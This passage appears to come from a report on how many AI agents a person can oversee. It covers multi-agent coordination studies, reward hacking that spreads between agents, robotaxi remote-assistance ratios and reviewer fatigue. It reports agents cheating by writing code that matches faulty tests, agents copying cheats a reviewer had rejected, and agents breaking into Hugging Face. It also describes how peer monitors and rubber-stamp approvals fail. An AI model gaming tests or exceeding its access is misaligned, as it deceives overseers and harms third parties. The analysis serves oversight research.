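In another version, a manager who saw none of the flag read reports from eight observers. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%, so the manager's model affected accuracy even though the number of links stayed the same. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about working fleets from such a simple game, and there is no reason to expect the figure of 16 in particular to carry over.

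### The work of coordination

Agents that work together spend part of their effort communicating with one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and web research.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Increase over one agent | Tasks solved |
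|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that all talk to one another | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator and workers, with contact between workers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, the teams that communicated took about four to six times as many turns and solved about the same share of tasks, but results varied widely by task. Teams with an orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, and 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

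The paper fits a power law to the number of turns for *n* agents:

T = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724.

The exponent is almost identical to the 1.73 that Rocha and colleagues found for group membership among animals, but this looks like a coincidence. The formula describes the number of turns rather than the number of links, and it was fitted to averages from different kinds of team with at most four agents. Within one kind of team, the number of turns grew much more slowly with size. It rose from 7.2 for one agent to 11.4 for three independent agents, an exponent of 0.42. For agents that all talk to one another, the exponent is 1.17. The steep overall curve therefore reflects a change in organization at least as much as a change in size.

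Such small teams also can't show whether overhead depends on the number of links. Three agents that all talk to one another have three links, and so does an orchestrator with three workers. The two designs have very different numbers of links only in larger groups. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while one kind of team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

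Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results, so they may be weaker evidence for central oversight than they seem. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed on 53%.

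Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range, from one to 32 agents building web applications. They measured the agents' use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total use therefore grew with an exponent below 1 in small teams and above 1 in large ones, so no single power law describes the whole range.

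Eight is not necessarily the best team size. Total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents, so one agent used the fewest tokens. This part of the study also did not measure the quality of the applications. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise beyond eight agents to coordination, noting that the number of possible pairs grows from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32. They did not count how many of those pairs communicated.

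### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that the additional communication often doesn't lead agents to catch one another's mistakes, which limits its value for oversight. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

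The teams' programs detected fewer cases than the single agents' programs with all five Claude models tested. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five for Opus 4.1, and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

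The paper's explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder stayed within its assigned part. The average gap on the sepsis task across the five models was 24 points, and it shrank to four points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

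This is good evidence but not proof. A language model labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts. Its input included each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The remedies that Srinivasan and colleagues tried are more informative about oversight links. They paired each coder with a separate reviewer, had coders review one another, and had the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a *safety lead*, a coder responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised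 the detection rate by 26 points over the ordinary team, and the combination raised it by 32.

Eight reviewers paired with eight coders make eight oversight links, the same number as a safety lead who checks everyone else on a team of nine. The lead's responsibility and authority can therefore explain why the lead worked better, while the number of links can't. All the teams in these two tasks were built around one manager and eight coders, so the study doesn't show whether one lead would be enough for 80 coders.

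### How cheating spreads

A link between agents can also do harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

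Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

Whether agents cheated depended on contact with a cheater, not on group size. When agents saw no earlier work by others, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. Smaller experiments, which changed only what the agents saw, support the same conclusion. Seeing a single cheat labelled as accepted raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

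Cheating does not always spread. All the network trials used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. A fleet's risk therefore depends heavily on which model it runs.

The most important result for oversight is that agents copied cheats a reviewer had already rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (about a third) cheated anyway. One possible reason is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

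Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one honest agent had posted a warning and 2 after two honest agents had. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. An overseer who corrects a wrong approval an hour later may therefore find that the cheat has already spread. A note saying that an audit had reversed the approval reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

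### More links, more exposure

*Bad behaviour can spread through the same links that agents use to check each other, so adding links does not always add oversight.* Suppose 5% of a fleet's agents cheat. An agent with six randomly chosen contacts has a 26% chance of having at least one cheater among them. With ten contacts, the chance is 40%. With 33 contacts, the number after tenfold growth along the line for spatial proximity, it is 82%. Many more agents would then be in contact with a cheater, even if the share of cheaters stayed the same.

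This is an inference. Honest warnings would also reach more agents, and one cheat among 33 examples might have less influence than one among six. Vaid gave every agent six neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

False beliefs can spread the same way. Pavlova and Tanaka describe an independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that a few agents wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a message board and helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did.

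Designs in which agents monitor one another seem especially exposed to the spread of cheating, because a monitor has to read the work it checks. If the monitor also does the same kind of work, each cheat it catches shows it a way to cheat. A company could reduce this risk by using overseers that do none of the work and by keeping rejected work out of the shared record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected work from the record stops cheating from spreading.

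Restricting contact between workers may not reduce performance much. On the financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study, independent agents did 57% better than a single agent, agents that all talked to one another did 75% better, and workers that communicated only with an orchestrator did 81% better. An orchestrator could still pass a cheat to every worker, so it would be the first agent to check.

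## Oversight ratios in working deployments

Some companies use remote staff to oversee large fleets, and publish enough data to calculate how many machines each person covers. Robotaxis are the clearest case, because their operators need people on duty whenever vehicles carry passengers.

### Waymo's 43 vehicles per person

In February 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per person, far more than the four to 12 machines one person could handle in most of the experiments with drones, robots and missiles.

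The staff can cover so many vehicles because they don't watch them. Waymo described the process in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies together, starting with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora. According to Waymo, a vehicle in an ambiguous situation sends a question, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle, and software assigns it to a free person with the right training. The person usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Meanwhile the vehicle keeps control, usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives, and can reject the answer.

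Waymo's vehicles share a pool of on-call overseers. The company provides more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 people on duty day and night, the staff work about 11,800 hours a week. That leaves less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests and dealing with collisions, which is too little to follow whole rides.

The figure of 43 also depends on which vehicles and people are counted. It includes vehicles that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 vehicles would be on the road at once, or 23 per person on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, or one employee for about every ten vehicles in the fleet. Comparing Waymo's ratio with another company's requires first checking that both used the same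 count.

### What the seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that every company refused to disclose how often its staff step in. None of the companies' letters gives a ratio of staff to vehicles either. Waymo treats its ratio as confidential, although its letter contains the two numbers needed for a rough estimate. Without knowing how often staff step in, outsiders can't tell whether 43 vehicles keep a person busy for a tenth of a shift or nearly all of it.

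The companies disclosed more about working conditions and what their staff can do. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times and don't include the time a person needs to answer.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Working hours | Typical delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | 12-hour shifts | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 6 h 55 min of active work | 100–140 |
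| Motional | No | Not disclosed | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | Not disclosed | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | Typically 9-hour shifts | 150 from the US, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (worst case 333) |

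Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious safety concern. These differences would matter a great deal if people steered the vehicles remotely. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when a person takes several seconds to give advice, though the scene can still change before the advice arrives.

Differences in working hours may matter more for oversight. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and other breaks. Overseers at two companies could therefore end their shifts with very different levels of fatigue, even if the number of vehicles per person is the same.

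Zoox's letter describes managing workload without a fixed ratio. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This is close to Reid and colleagues' recommendation to set a maximum load per reviewer for AI agents. Zoox didn't disclose the threshold or how often it has reduced service.

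All seven companies said that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but that safeguard failed at least once. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed, but it has no evidence that either did. The case shows that a vehicle can act on a person's mistake even when it is supposed to check the advice, though one case can't show how often staff give wrong answers.

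Several companies look for such mistakes. Waymo checks a sample of its staff's work and suspends the certification of anyone who makes an error until they have retrained. Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. These checks start from cases in which a vehicle was in contact with a staff member, so they are unlikely to find a vehicle that should have asked for help and didn't.

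### A ratio set by law

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow remote monitoring of driverless taxis, with at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Other highly automated passenger and freight vehicles must have trained safety personnel on board.

At that ratio, 3,000 taxis on the road would need 1,000 operators on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has. A Chinese operator who monitors three taxis could look at each one every minute, while Waymo's staff see a vehicle only when it requests help. Because the jobs differ, the gap in staffing doesn't show that either group is more careful or efficient.

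A legal minimum guarantees that somebody is on duty, which matters when a company has a financial reason to cut staff. It also makes the number of operators grow in proportion to the fleet (an exponent of 1), even if the vehicles come to need much less help. A regulator could instead limit how busy staff may be or how long a vehicle may wait for an answer, but it would need the figures that the American companies withheld. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance.

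### Whether the ratio changes as fleets grow

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, it would need about 93 people on duty for 4,000 vehicles and about 470 for 20,000. Without a newer staff count, outsiders can't tell whether the ratio has changed.

Waymo expects to need fewer people per vehicle. According to its letter, better software has reduced the number of requests per mile, so requests don't rise in proportion to miles driven. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote sessions in 2022 and now account for only about 6%. Motional published only these shares, not the number of sessions. If the number of other sessions stayed the same, the total fell by nearly 90%, but if other sessions increased, the total may have fallen less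 or even risen.

Better software could easily be mistaken for a scaling law. Suppose Waymo's mileage grows fivefold along with its fleet while requests per mile halve. The staff's workload then grows 2.5 times, so it would appear to scale with fleet size with an exponent of 0.57, even though the saving came entirely from the drop in requests per mile. A company that added vehicles without improving its software would still have an exponent of 1, apart from the modest saving that the square-root staffing rule allows in a shared pool. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare fleets of different sizes that run the same software in similar cities.

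### How developers check coding agents

Software agents rarely have dedicated remote staff. The person who wants the work done usually also checks it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they check their agents' work. Twelve of them used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

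Developers did much of their oversight before an agent started. They wrote instruction files that explained the project to the agent, and some listed actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files. Then they drafted a plan with the agent and broke large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. When an agent misunderstood the plan, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code by hand and gave it to the agent as a starting point.

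Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through was also difficult. One developer found that redirecting it didn't help, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because developers didn't know the code as well as code they had written themselves. They also had to restart the review after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

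One instruction file can guide 100 copies of an agent, so the effort of writing it hardly depends on the number of agents. The effort of planning and review grows with the number of tasks, because each task needs its own plan and each result needs its own review. Setting rules in advance can prevent some mistakes, but the developer still has to find the rest.

To get through the reviews, developers relied on four shortcuts.

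| Shortcut | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Reading the code | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | The tests may be incomplete or wrong |
| Skimming code, explanations and summaries | Time on each result | Small errors are easy to miss |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Learning the subject | The developer can't recognize a mistake |

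Some of these are riskier than they look. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments passed a faulty test by giving the wrong answer it expected, so a developer who looked only at test results would have approved their code. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but different models often make the same mistakes.

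Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can read. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, which may be why so few developers watched their agents. Waiting until the end to check would be riskier on a task that runs for many hours.

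The shortcuts also help explain how one person can run several agents at once. The developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* typically ran three sessions. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes between reviews. If a proper review takes four minutes, the fan-out formula gives a limit of six agents per person. If the developer instead spends one minute looking at the test results, the limit rises to 21, but the work is checked less thoroughly.

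### Fatigue

Supervising AI can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way.

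Axios reported in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) that 14% of AI users said they had experienced such fatigue. The risk was highest for people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Self-reported productivity was higher among people who used up to three AI tools and dropped among those who used four or more.

The survey counted tools, and a person can run ten agents in one tool, so this result does not imply a limit of three agents. People who use four tools may also have more demanding jobs. In the survey's example of high oversight, the worker reads and interprets text from a language model, while an agent that handles administrative tasks counts as low oversight. The trade publication ITPro reports that such fatigue was most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% in software engineering and about 9% in management. If supervising many agents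 were the main cause, the rate would probably be highest among software engineers. The survey is better evidence that careful checking tires people than of how many agents a person can supervise before tiring.

Fatigue depends on management as well as workload. It was less common where managers provided training and support. The robotaxi companies' rules on breaks and shifts also address fatigue, but a developer who runs agents alone usually has nobody to enforce a break.

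### Oversight in name only

A company can assign a person to every agent and still have little real oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, argues that current agent systems tend to produce this result. The user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe, and repeated permission requests turn approval into a reflex, so the user remains the nominal overseer but stops checking the agent.

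The paper also applies an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare emergency that still needs a person. If so, an overseer's capacity can decline, and a developer who can competently check six agents today may be worse at it after a year of writing hardly any code.

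Poor oversight could make itself worse, because developers of AI systems often treat users' approval as a sign of success and may train on it. Tired people approve plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, so training could produce more such plans, whether or not they are sound. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it in a working system.

Its evidence for the loss of skill is also indirect. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, from people using chatbots and from users' accounts of their own experience. The paper's account of how developers check coding agents relies partly on the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two aren't independent evidence.

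The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize as it goes. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. The paper has a stronger answer to those who expect better tools to solve the problem, which is that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a bad result. This is consistent with the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a better interface made people faster and more confident but didn't help them reject more wrong answers.

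Many of the paper's remedies concern the job rather than the software. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the person who checks a result from the person who benefits from its approval. Robotaxi companies already do some of this. Their remote staff's main job is checking, and they train on simulations or recorded events. Developers who oversee their own agents have neither the dedicated role nor the training unless their employer provides it.

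### What managers' spans can add

Employers have much longer experience with how many people one manager can lead. Harter's *Span of Control*, written for Gallup, reports that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, while the median stayed at five or six. The average rose largely because teams of 25 or more became more common, and 13% of managers now lead teams that large. The typical human span one might apply to AI could therefore be six or 12, depending on whether one uses the median or the average.

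One division of Meta has 50 employees per manager, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg attributes the wider trend toward more employees per manager to cost cutting and to AI tools that take over administrative work. These changes don't show that managers can now lead more people.

Gallup's data suggest that what managers do matters more than the size of their teams. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team. Among the rest, about one in four were engaged. This is a correlation, and engaged employees may be more likely to find feedback meaningful.

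Harter says 15 to 30 minutes of such conversation with each person a week is enough. That takes three to six hours for 12 people and 12.5 to 25 hours for 50. The typical manager spends 40% of the time on work other than leading, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week. A manager with 50 people could therefore fit in 15-minute conversations but not 30-minute ones. Managers who spent more than 40% of their time on their own work were less engaged, and the gap widened as their teams grew. Developers who write code while overseeing agents have a similar double role.

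The comparison is limited because engagement measures how people feel about their work, not whether their manager notices mistakes. Employees can also raise problems without being asked, and they remember last week's feedback. An agent may do neither unless someone designed the system for it.

### Runs too large to follow

In the largest runs, a ratio of agents to people means little for individual checks. One person dividing an eight-hour day equally among the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would have had about three seconds for each. A person reading one item a minute would have needed about 29 working weeks to get through the roughly 70,000 messages and files from the run that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

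People can still oversee such a run as a whole. They can limit what the agents can access, set alarms, stop everything at once and examine the final result. This gives them one oversight link to the run instead of 10,000 links to agents. That can be adequate if one agent's mistake stays inside the run and a final check can catch it, as when a computer verifies a formal proof, but not if a single agent can break into another company's system before anyone looks at the result.

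### What a ratio leaves out

A company's oversight ratio is a staffing decision that depends on wages, how often the machines need help, how much harm a mistake can do and what the law requires, as well as how much a person can handle. Waymo's 43 vehicles per person may be close to the limit of what its staff can manage or far below it. The share of time staff are busy and the time vehicles wait for an answer would be better evidence of how close they are to that limit, but neither would show the faults that people miss.

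*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, as Reid and colleagues do. Two companies could each have 40 agents per person, yet reviewers at one might catch 90% of the planted errors and reviewers at the other only 40%. The paper also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Either pattern may mean that a reviewer has stopped reading closely, though reviews can also get shorter as a reviewer gains experience. All these measures have drawbacks, because an employer could use them to monitor and punish staff, and reviewers who know the targets may work to meet them rather than to find faults.

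On-call oversight also needs a test for cases that never reach the staff. A robotaxi company could have people review a random sample of rides in which the vehicle never requested help, and count how often it should have. A company with on-call overseers for its AI agents could do the same with tasks the agents completed without requesting help.
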